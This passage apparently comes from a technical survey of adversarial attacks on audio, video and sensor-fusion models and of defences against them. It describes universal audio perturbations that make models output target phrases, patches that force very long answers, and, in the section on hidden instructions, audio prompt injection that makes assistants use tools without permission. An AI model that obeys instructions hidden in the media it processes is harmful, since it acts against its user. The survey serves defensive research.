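Developers who build on a public encoder, such as Whisper's, may keep their language model and its safety training secret. But an attacker can still download the encoder, which processes all the sound before it reaches the language model.

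Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, used this to compute a universal perturbation. They generated a spoken version of a target phrase and recorded the encoder's output for it, frame by frame. They then searched for one perturbation δ that gives other recordings nearly the same output:

min over δ of the average over x and t of [ 1 − cos(Eₜ(x + δ), Eₜ(target)) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.02.

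Eₜ is the encoder's output for frame t, and the average covers many recordings x. The limit is 2% of the maximum amplitude, or 34 dB below it. The attack does not compute a gradient through the language model, so it ran 3.7 times as fast as an attack on the whole system and used half the memory.

Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open model with a Whisper encoder. They computed the perturbations on audiobook recordings and tested them on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections.

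| Target phrase | Average success rate | Lowest of the three collections |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 72.8% | 61.0% |
| "Unlock the door" | 92.6% | 85.5% |
| "I will delete your data" | 91.5% | 89.0% |

Random noise at the same level never produced any of the phrases. These are strong results for a universal attack with a precise target. This perturbation controls up to five words, while the segment that silences Whisper had to control only one token. However, this perturbation can alter the whole recording.

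An attack counted as a success if the model's transcript matched the phrase, so the test doesn't show that an assistant would open a door. Ziv and colleagues call the perturbation imperceptible but support this with spectrograms, not a listening test. They tested only one model, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on a product with a retrained encoder.

Lu and colleagues tested TVA, their attack on public video encoders, against models that developers had built on those encoders, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Three of the models locate actions in long videos using features from a frozen VideoMAE encoder, and TVA lowered their mAP from about 0.50 to below 0.01. A fourth, AdaTAD, uses a fine-tuned version of the encoder, which gave some protection. Ordinary repeated FGSM on the public encoder cut AdaTAD's mAP only from 0.532 to 0.211, but the strongest version of TVA cut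 it to 0.031.

Lu and colleagues also attacked language models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Language model | Public encoder attacked | TVA | FGSM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA, 20 kinds of question | LanguageBind | 42.1% | 25.8% |
| VideoChat2, 3 kinds of question | QFormer | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 3 kinds of question | SigLIP | 61.4% | 59.1% |

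On VideoChat2 and LLaVA-NeXT, a standard attack on the same encoder did almost as well as TVA, so access to the encoder seems to matter more for these models than the refinements Lu and colleagues added. The success rate also varied widely by type of question. On Video-LLaVA, it was 79% for questions about fine details of an action but 20% for questions about whether an object had changed state.

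### Altering only the sound of a video

Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (*SoundBreak*, 2026) tested whether an attacker can make a model answer questions about a video incorrectly by altering only the soundtrack. They computed a ten-second universal perturbation for VideoLLaMA2 and repeated it for the length of each video. They tried six objectives, each aimed at a different stage of the model, and then all six together. The table gives the results on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from AVQA, a collection in which many questions require both sound and picture. The last column compares the perturbation's energy with that of the original sound.

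| Objective | Attack success rate | Relative energy |
|---|---|---|
| Make the correct answer less likely | 10.3% | 14 |
| Change the audio encoder's output | 89.1% | 1.5 |
| Reduce attention to the video | 18.7% | 1.3 |
| Increase attention to the sound | 56.2% | 0.9 |
| Make attention random | 17.2% | 1.0 |
| Change the language model's internal features | 15.1% | 0.9 |
| All six together | 96.0% | 4.2 |

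The audio encoder was the weakest stage. The perturbation that targeted it did far more harm than the one that targeted the answer directly, even though it had only about a ninth of the energy, so loudness doesn't explain the difference.

The results also depended on how long the attacker trained the perturbation and on the random starting point of the optimisation. The direct attack on the answer reached 93% when Hussain and colleagues trained it for longer on more examples. The table therefore shows which stage is quickest to attack, but does not prove that the later stages are robust.

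A listener would almost certainly notice the perturbation from the encoder attack. It has more energy than the soundtrack itself, and its budget ranged from 30% to 100% of full amplitude, compared with the 2% that Ziv and colleagues allowed. Hussain and colleagues describe the distortion as low, but they base that on a visual similarity score for spectrograms.

The combined attack cut accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%, much lower than guessing should give on a multiple-choice test. The perturbation was loud, but drowning out the sound cannot fully explain this drop, so it must also have pushed the model towards wrong answers. The model's average confidence in its answers fell only from 0.93 to 0.85, so a defender could not rely on low confidence to reveal the errors.

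The perturbation worked poorly on other kinds of video. The encoder attack trained on AVQA succeeded on 12.9% of questions about musical performances, and one trained on musical performances succeeded on 2.3% of AVQA questions. On a third collection, the model described everyday scenes and another language model judged its descriptions. Every attack objective scored between 42% and 59% on this collection, including those that had hardly worked on AVQA, but much of that score probably comes from loud noise in general or from normal variation in the descriptions.

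Hussain and colleagues measured less than 5% transfer to two other models, Qwen 2.5 Omni and Qwen 3 Omni. They used the direct attack on the answer, which had succeeded only 10.3% of the time on the model it was made for, so the test could not have shown much transfer. In separate, more informative measurements, the encoder attack lowered the average similarity between clean and altered sounds to 0.50 in VideoLLaMA2's encoder, but only to 0.75 and 0.70 in the encoders of the Qwen models.

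All these attacks altered a file. In the version published in July 2026, Hussain and colleagues added a fourth model and simulated room echoes, and reported that the perturbations remained effective.

### A patch that lengthens the answer

A language model cannot process every frame of a long video, so the software usually samples a few and then pools their features. Both steps can weaken an attack. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames. If the software samples 16 of them, a change to one randomly chosen frame has about a 5% chance of reaching the model. Pooling then averages neighbouring features. If four features change in unrelated directions, their average changes by about half as much as each feature does (1/√4), but if all four change in the same way, the average changes by the full amount.

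An attacker can avoid both problems by putting the same pattern in every frame. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did this with a small square patch in the corner of the picture. The goal was to slow the model down by making its answers longer, rather than to make them wrong. A language model takes roughly the same time to produce each token, so a 400-token answer takes far longer than "yes".

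One attack uses a single patch, trained on many videos, to make a long, repetitive text more likely and a short answer, or the marker that ends an answer, less likely. This is the opposite of the attack that silences Whisper by making it produce the end marker immediately. The attacker needs full access to the model to train the patch, but can then add it to new videos without further computation.

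The next table gives average results on BDDX, a collection of driving videos with questions that usually need very short answers. Tang and colleagues capped every answer at 512 tokens.

| Model | Tokens, clean | Tokens, patch | Time, clean | Time, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2 | 395 | 0.16 s | 15.6 s |
| Video-LLaVA | 2 | 411 | 0.38 s | 11.5 s |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28 | 334 | 1.12 s | 9.4 s |

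The paper's abstract reports a more than 15-fold increase in delay, but the measurements for Qwen3-VL show about 15 extra seconds, nearly a hundredfold increase. The size of the effect varied across experiments with the same model and dataset, which gave averages of 173, 395 and 487 tokens.

In the experiment that gave 173 tokens, a small additive perturbation produced answers of two tokens, the same as with no attack. Tang and colleagues conclude that pooling filters out small changes to pixels, which is too broad because TVA changed many answers with additive perturbations of at most 8/255. However, TVA computes a new perturbation for each video and only has to change the answer, which is much easier than finding a single faint pattern that adds hundreds of tokens to the answer for any video.

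The "universal" patch also does not work on every kind of video. A patch trained on BDDX made LLaVA-NeXT-Video write an average of 487 tokens on another set of driving videos. On general videos, the model averaged 63 tokens with the patch and 89 without any attack.

Tang and colleagues also simulated a driving assistant that must finish one answer before it starts the next. If answer t takes rₜ seconds to generate and new requests arrive every Δ seconds, the total delay is

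Dₜ = rₜ + max(0, Dₜ₋₁ − Δ).

If each answer takes 10 seconds and a new request arrives every 2 seconds, the delay grows from 10 seconds for the first request to 18 for the second and 26 for the third. Tang and colleagues assume that a driver needs 2.72 seconds to take back control, so a warning this late would be useless.

A car that needs only a "yes" or "no" could stop the model after a few tokens, which would remove most of the delay but might leave the car without a usable answer. The simulated attacker also adds the patch to every frame before it reaches the model. A real attacker would need to access the data link or fix something in front of the camera, because an object on the road would not stay in one corner of the picture.

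### Driving models that describe video

*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* tests whether perturbations computed on the public encoder LanguageBind can change how three models describe driving videos. Dolphins was made for driving, and the other two are general-purpose models.

| Model | BDD100K videos | nuScenes scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 71.0% | 83.0% |
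| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.2% | 47.1% |

These success rates are hard to interpret because the paper compares descriptions by word overlap, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across the two. "The car slows down for a pedestrian" and "the vehicle reduces speed because someone is crossing" mean nearly the same thing, but they share only one word out of 14, an overlap of 7%. "The light ahead is red" and "the light ahead is green" have an overlap of 67%, though mistaking one for the other could cause a crash.

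Video-LLaVA uses LanguageBind as its own encoder, so the attack on it is not really black-box and should have the highest success rate. Yet the rate was higher on Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different encoder, so the success rate may count many harmless changes of wording as successes. The paper describes Dolphins as more robust than the general models, but a model that describes every scene in similar phrases would also score well on this measure. The experiments measure descriptions, so they do not show whether a car would drive differently.

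### Instructions hidden in sound and images

An adversarial example made for a classifier changes the label the model gives an input, while a hidden instruction changes what the model does for its user. For example, if someone asks an assistant to summarise a recording of a meeting and another participant has altered the sound, the assistant might send an email that the user did not ask for. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the model only through the material it processes.

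The attack is possible because the language model receives the user's request and the recording in one sequence, with no reliable boundary between commands and data. It is harder than causing a wrong label because the attacker has to control what the model writes without knowing what the user will ask.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, found that the threat is widespread. They tested 13 open models that accept sound and six kinds of unwanted behaviour, from ignoring the recording to using tools without permission. Average success rates were 79% to 96% with user requests not used to prepare the attack. SpeechGPT, an older model, was much harder to control, with rates of 15% to 42%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had earlier shown that both images and sounds can carry such instructions,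 but only in a few examples and with changes that people could notice.

Simple precautions did not stop the attack. Chen and colleagues added a warning with examples to one model's instructions, which lowered the success rate by less than seven percentage points for most of the behaviours. When they asked the model to check whether its own answer fitted the user's request, it caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. This check worked better for openly malicious behaviour than for false claims that the recording was inaudible, which look like ordinary failures.

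Altered sounds and images can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Transfer to closed models

Three of these studies also attacked commercial systems, whose weights an attacker cannot normally inspect. The table shows what the attackers used instead of those weights.

| Commercial system | What the attacker used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan | Public CLIP encoders | 3% |
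| Amazon Titan | The same, plus about 18,000 queries per image | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SigLIP, a public image encoder | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | SigLIP | 33.3% |
| Microsoft and Mistral voice agents | Open versions of the same models | 52% to 98% |
| A larger Mistral voice agent | An open model with the same audio encoder | 14% to 65% |

The rates measure different things. Zhang and colleagues required one particular wrong label from Titan, which turns images and text into vectors. Lu and colleagues counted any wrong answer to a question about an action from Gemini and GPT-5 mini, which is easier to cause. They also used a budget of 16/255, twice that of their other tests. Chen and colleagues required the voice agents to carry out a chosen behaviour, and the ranges cover different behaviours.

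The results on voice agents are the clearest evidence that attacks transfer better between models that share parts. The attack worked best when the attacker could download nearly the same model. It was less reliable when only the encoder matched, especially when the target was exact text such as a web link. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern among public encoders. Illusions computed on one version of CLIP worked every time on ImageBind, which extends that version, but only 1% of the time on AudioCLIP, which extends another. Illusions computed on both versions together fooled ImageBind and a partly trained AudioCLIP that was still close to CLIP, but they did not transfer to the finished AudioCLIP.

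The Titan results show that queries can partly make up for not knowing the encoder. At Amazon's price, the queries cost about $1.08 per image. The attack's success rate rose from 30% with queries alone to 42% when it started from public encoders, but Zhang and colleagues tested only 50 images, so the difference is about six images and could be due to chance.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5 mini are both well behind the leading models of late 2026, and none of the three studies tested those.

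## Defences that use agreement between inputs

An attacker who alters the sound of a video leaves the picture unchanged, and a patch that hides a car from a camera does not change the car's radar echo. The unaltered inputs still describe the real scene, so a defender can look for an input that conflicts with the rest.

### Two inputs show a conflict, three allow a vote

When two inputs disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong. If a car's camera shows an empty road while its LiDAR shows another vehicle, an attacker may have hidden a real vehicle from the camera or used a laser to make the LiDAR detect a false one. If a radar also detected the vehicle, two of the three sensors would indicate that it is real.

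A majority vote still loses accuracy under attack. Suppose three classifiers, one per sensor, each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and make independent errors. The majority is then right 97.2% of the time. If an attacker forces one classifier to be wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 81% of the time. A single clean sensor would be right 90% of the time, but a defender who doesn't know which sensor is clean can't choose it.

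### Training a model to find the odd one out

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues replaced the vote with a network trained to identify which input disagrees with the others. They took an ordinary feature-level fusion model trained on clean data, froze its encoders, and added two parts.

1. An odd-one-out network compares the features z₁, …, zₖ of the k inputs and returns k + 1 probabilities. The first k give the probability that each input is the altered one, and the last gives the probability that all are clean.
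2. A gated fusion layer contains k + 1 small networks. Network eᵢ combines the features of every input except input i, and eₖ₊₁ combines them all.

If oᵢ is the i-th probability from the odd-one-out network, the layer's output is

z_out = o₁e₁(z) + o₂e₂(z) + … + oₖ₊₁eₖ₊₁(z).

For example, if the odd-one-out network gives a 90% probability that the sound is altered and 10% that everything is clean, the sound affects the output only through the last term, which has a weight of 0.1.

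During training, a ten-step PGD attack alters each input in turn, targeting the whole model, including the gate. The odd-one-out network needs no extra labels because the training procedure already records which input it altered. At the same time, the fusion layer learns to give the right answer on the clean example and on each attacked version. Attacking every input matters because training a fused model against attacks on one channel can weaken it against attacks on another.

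The team tested three tasks with three inputs each. In EPIC-Kitchens, the model uses the picture, the motion between frames and the sound to name the action in a first-person kitchen video. In KITTI, it finds cars using a camera image, LiDAR depth and depth estimated from stereo images. In CMU-MOSI, it uses video, sound and text to judge whether a film review is positive. The table gives average precision for car detection and accuracy for the other two tasks. The last column gives results for a model trained without the attacked input, to indicate what a perfect gate might achieve.

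| Task and attacked input | Standard fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Model without that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, none | 30.2% | 31.4% | – |
| Kitchen actions, picture | 0.0% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| Kitchen actions, motion | 0.0% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Kitchen actions, sound | 0.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| Cars, none | 93.5% | 90.6% | – |
| Cars, camera image | 14.3% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Cars, LiDAR depth | 1.6% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
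| Cars, stereo depth | 3.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| Film reviews, none | 79.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Film reviews, sound | 56.9% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Film reviews, video | 51.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| Film reviews, text | 39.5% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

With standard fusion, the model failed when one input was altered, even though the other two were clean. Odd-one-out fusion came within six percentage points of the last column in every case, with little or no loss of performance on clean data. An older gated design trained on the same kinds of attack detected cars with an average precision of only 42% to 57%, so much of the gain seems to come from learning to identify the altered input.

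The method works best when the inputs carry overlapping information. On KITTI, where all three inputs contain information about the same shapes, the odd-one-out network identified the altered input at least 93.5% of the time. On EPIC-Kitchens it did so 73% to 89% of the time and wrongly flagged a third of the clean clips. These false alarms did not lower accuracy on them, probably because the gate blends its networks instead of switching between them, and because two unaltered inputs are often enough for an accurate prediction.

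These are good results against an adaptive attack, but the attack in the test closely resembled the one in training. A longer attack could do better. The KITTI inputs are also less independent than assumed in the test, because the stereo depth comes from camera images. A pattern on a real object could alter both the camera image and the stereo depth, and the LiDAR would then look like the outlier.

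### When there are only sound and picture

A model that takes only sound and picture cannot use a majority vote to settle a disagreement between them. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Liang and colleagues studied how attackers can exploit such models. They trained eight classifiers on Kinetics-Sounds, one for each combination of two picture encoders, two sound encoders and two ways of merging features.

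One-step FGSM examples fooled the model they were made for 78.3% of the time and the other seven models 31.7% of the time on average. The team then added two terms to the attack to make it transfer better to other models.

The temporal invariance attack exploits redundancy over time. A clip of a barking dog shows much the same dog in every frame, so different models are likely to rely on features that persist. The attack searches for a perturbation that causes an error while keeping the average feature value steady from one moment to the next. It also randomly alters copies of the clip, for instance by masking parts of them, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on particular frames.

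The modality misalignment attack pushes the features of the sound and the picture apart. If a and v are those features, the combined attack maximises

L − λ₁ · (variance of a and v over time) − λ₂ · cos(a, v),

where L is the classification loss and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. Zhang, Liang and colleagues chose the last term after comparing four existing attacks, in which better transfer went with lower similarity between sound and picture.

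The combined attack reached an average success rate of 95.2% across the eight models. When the attacker used seven models to attack the eighth, the success rate was 100% every time.

The misalignment term would be a poor choice against a defender who checks agreement, because it creates the conflict that an odd-one-out network is designed to detect. An attacker who knows about the check could reverse the sign of that term and search for errors that keep the two inputs similar, but this change might make the attack transfer less well.

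The paper's own defence is a cheaper form of adversarial training.

1. Cut each clip into short segments and sample some of the frames and sound in each.
2. Compute one perturbation per segment that works on all the samples.
3. Apply it to the whole segment and train on the result.
4. Make training harder in repeated cycles by increasing the number of attack steps, the share of the clip used and the share of fusion-layer neurons switched off at random.

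Sampling more frames improved robustness but took longer, and the gain became small at high sampling rates. Under the combined attack, adversarially trained models beat other defences by 10.9 percentage points. The new method beat the next best, an adversarially trained version of Yang, Wei and colleagues' certifiable training, by only 2.28 points on average. It was also trained on the attack used in the test, which probably helped.

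The measured robustness may be an overestimate. Repeated FGSM sometimes did worse than a single step, even with full access to the model, and attacks computed on seven other models could do better than white-box attacks. A well-tuned white-box attack should do at least as well as both.

### MMCert: voting on random subsets

The evidence for both defences above depends on how well the tester attacks them. MMCert, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, instead provides a proof of robustness against an attacker who can alter a limited number of elements in each input. It draws a small random subset of each input, such as a few video frames and a few audio samples, and classifies the subsets together. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label.

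The proof rests on the fact that most small subsets miss the altered elements. Suppose input i has nᵢ elements, the attacker alters rᵢ of them, and the defender draws kᵢ. The share of draws that contain no altered element is

s = ∏ᵢ C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. The attacker can affect only the remaining share, 1 − s. In the worst case, all of those draws had voted for the winning label and now vote for the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by 2(1 − s). The answer is therefore safe if the lead is larger than that.

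For example, suppose an attacker alters 2 of 100 video frames and 1 of 50 pieces of sound, and the defender draws 10 of the frames and 5 of the pieces of sound.

- The share of draws with clean video is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) = 80.9%.
- The share with clean sound is 45/50 = 90%.
- The share in which both are clean is 0.809 × 0.9 = 72.8%.

The attacker can affect 27.2% of draws, so any lead above 54.4 percentage points is safe. For example, a label that wins the vote 80% to 20% has a lead of 60 points and is safe.

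Wang, Fu and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Each recording had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples, and each draw contained 5 of the frames and 1,000 of the audio samples. With up to 8 frames and 8 audio samples altered, MMCert guaranteed the right answer for more than 40% of recordings. Randomized ablation, an earlier method that draws from one combined pool of frames and audio samples, guaranteed it for none.

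Part of that difference comes from using only 100 votes. Even if all 100 agree, the statistical test guarantees only that the winning label's true share is at least about 91%. In this case, the formula requires a lead of 78 percentage points for MMCert, which 100 votes can establish, and 92 for randomized ablation, which is too high. The same limit explains why MMCert's guarantee falls to zero with 10 altered elements per input, where the required lead is 93 points. More votes would extend both guarantees but take more computation.

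MMCert also beat randomized ablation at marking which pixels of a KITTI image show road, but its guarantee there covers very few altered pixels. Each random draw contained 9,000 of the 465,750 camera pixels. Once an attacker alters 36 camera pixels, more than half of the draws contain at least one of them, and the guarantee fails however large the winning label's lead is. A sticker on a nearby car covers thousands of pixels. Drawing fewer pixels would let the guarantee cover more altered pixels but give the model less information.

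MMCert combines several inputs but does not use a clean sensor to check an altered one. If the attacker controls the whole camera image, every sample drawn from it contains altered pixels, and the proof gives no guarantee even if the LiDAR data is clean.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

Another 2024 method certifies changes that affect the camera and the LiDAR together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, considered a car ahead that turns by up to 30° or changes its distance from 10 to 15 metres. They added random noise to both inputs, took the median of the detector's outputs, and checked many small steps between the extremes. The guarantee weakens with the combined size of the change between steps,

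√((Mₓ/σₓ)² + (Mₚ/σₚ)²),

where Mₓ and Mₚ are the changes in the image and the point cloud, and σₓ and σₚ are the strengths of the noise. Dividing each change by its own noise puts pixels and metres on one scale.

The next table shows the share of 62 simulated scenes in which the guarantee held over the full range. "Found" means the detector reports the car with confidence above 0.8, and "located" means the predicted 3D box has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

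| Detector | Turned: found | Turned: located | Moved: found | Moved: located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones. That is true of CLOCs in three of the four columns, but FocalsConv has no guarantee when the car moves. The scenes were also easy, since every detector scored 100% on them without noise or attack. Certifying one scene against rotation took 600,000 noisy samples, though a developer can do this before the system goes into use.

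This combined size is also why certifying each input separately does not certify both together. Suppose the classifier assigns the same label to 90% of noisy copies. If an attacker changes either the image or the point cloud by σ, at least Φ(1.28 − 1) = 61% of copies still receive that label. If both change by σ, the guarantee drops to Φ(1.28 − √2) = 45%, too low to ensure a majority.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) solves a harder version of this problem, where the attacker both swaps words in a text and changes an image within an ℓ2 limit. The usual formula does not apply because word changes are discrete and pixel changes are continuous. The proof ranks every noisy copy of the text-image pair by how much more likely the attack makes it, and assumes that the model fails on the copies whose likelihood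 rises most.

In a test on memes whose text and picture are harmless separately but hateful together, an MMCert-style method certified none of them, whatever share of the elements it kept, because random subsets destroy the combination that makes the meme hateful. Comparing inputs for agreement has a similar limit, because it requires inputs that repeat some of the same information, and the text and picture of these memes carry different information.

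None of these proofs covers a complete multimodal language model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that certifying the whole path from fusion to generated text is still a challenge.

### Physical checks between camera, LiDAR and radar

A vehicle's software can also check whether the sensors' readings could describe the same physical object. Khan and colleagues observe that camera attacks mostly change what an object seems to be, while LiDAR attacks change its apparent shape or position and radar attacks change its apparent motion. Because these errors differ, one sensor's data can expose an error in another's.

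For example, if the LiDAR places a car 50 metres away and then 49 metres away a tenth of a second later, its readings imply that the gap is closing at 10 metres per second. Radar measures closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo. A radar reading near zero would mean that at least one sensor is wrong.

Some checks need only one kind of sensor. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) tests whether a LiDAR object moves as a real one would. *ADoPT* (2023) applies a similar test to the raw points, because a detector may miss small objects such as pedestrians. Yang, Lin and colleagues' odd-one-out network worked better on features than on finished outputs, which also favours checking early. Sahu and colleagues look for conflicts between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. Comparing cameras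 helps less if one source of interference disturbs them all in the same way.

As with consistency checks on video, an attacker who knows about a check can search for changes that cause the desired error without raising an alarm. The check still rules out many attacks that would otherwise work, but it cannot detect errors that leave the sensors in agreement.

Several published attacks already meet that condition. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false LiDAR points in line with a real car, so the points were consistent with the camera image. An object shaped to hide from both the camera and the LiDAR creates no conflict between them. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a projector attack that switches on only in short bursts to avoid anomaly detectors.

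Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attacker who creates the same false object in the camera image and the LiDAR scan. They inserted matching cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes, and the detector reported 85.5% of them. However, they didn't compare this with LiDAR points inserted alone, so the result doesn't show how much the matching image helped. They also edited recorded data, whereas a real attacker would have to align both signals in space and keep them synchronised to within tens of milliseconds while the vehicle moves.

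Researchers have still done little to test how well fusion stops attacks in practice. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or positioning and found that only four had been tested against sensor fusion.

A second sensor also helps little if the model hardly relies on it. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied eight kinds of distortion to the camera images and three to the radar data of five fusion models. Even moderate camera distortions severely degraded performance, although the radar data was clean. Radar distortions had much less effect, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' heavy dependence on camera features. The comparison depends on how strong they made each distortion. Most of the camera distortions were types of blur, so an attack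 optimised against the models could do more harm.

### Honest disagreement and false alarms

Sensors often disagree even when nobody is attacking. A camera may detect a person on a poster where the LiDAR measures a flat wall, and a dirty lens can hide a car that the radar detects. A majority vote can also be wrong. In thick fog, the camera and the LiDAR may both miss a vehicle because fog scatters light, and a vote would then discard the radar's correct detection.

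Frequent checks produce many false alarms even when the error rate is low. Yang, Lin and colleagues' network wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean inputs on KITTI. At that rate, a system making ten checks per second would raise almost 1,400 false alarms an hour. If it raised an alarm only after flagging five inputs in a row, and errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about every 350 hours. But fog or a dirty lens affects many readings in succession, so the real rate would be much higher. Waiting for five checks also takes half a second, in which a car at 60 km/h travels about eight metres.

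Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets an attacker create more disagreement between inputs without being detected. Developers can instead vary the threshold with conditions, for instance by expecting less agreement at night. An attacker who can imitate bad conditions, perhaps by dazzling the camera, could then weaken the check before the main attack.

Training against more kinds of attack takes more computation. Odd-one-out training with three inputs needs three PGD attacks for every batch, or 30 forward and backward passes through the model. With the encoders frozen, it trained only 3.3% of the model's parameters on KITTI but about 65% on EPIC-Kitchens, so freezing does not always save much computation. Covering every set of inputs that an attacker might alter would require seven attacks per batch instead of three. More training cannot fully solve the problem, because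 an attacker who alters two of the three inputs so that they agree makes the clean input the odd one out.

### What to do after finding a conflict

The simplest response is to ignore the suspect input. This requires a model that works without it, and accuracy usually falls. In Yang, Lin and colleagues' kitchen test, a model without the picture scored 21.9%, while the standard model with all three inputs scored 30.2%. A system that drops one of three sensors also has only two left, so it cannot settle the next disagreement by majority vote.

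When a system has only two sensors and they disagree, the software needs a reason other than agreement to prefer one. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating each sensor's reliability, giving a degraded sensor less weight, and switching to a safe fallback if the degradation is severe. A blurred image or a burst of LiDAR noise can show which sensor has the problem, but a carefully made false object may leave no such sign.

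The vehicle can still slow down without knowing which sensor is wrong, just as it can when noise hides part of a LiDAR scan. At a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, slowing from 54 to 36 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 19 to 8 metres. Slowing down also gives the sensors more time to measure the disputed object before the vehicle reaches it.

If a car brakes when its sensors disagree, an attacker could cause a disagreement on purpose, and hard braking on a motorway may lead to a rear-end crash. Slowing gradually limits the harm from a false alarm but leaves less distance to stop if the obstacle is real. A voice assistant has an easier fallback, because it can ask the user to confirm a suspicious command before it acts.
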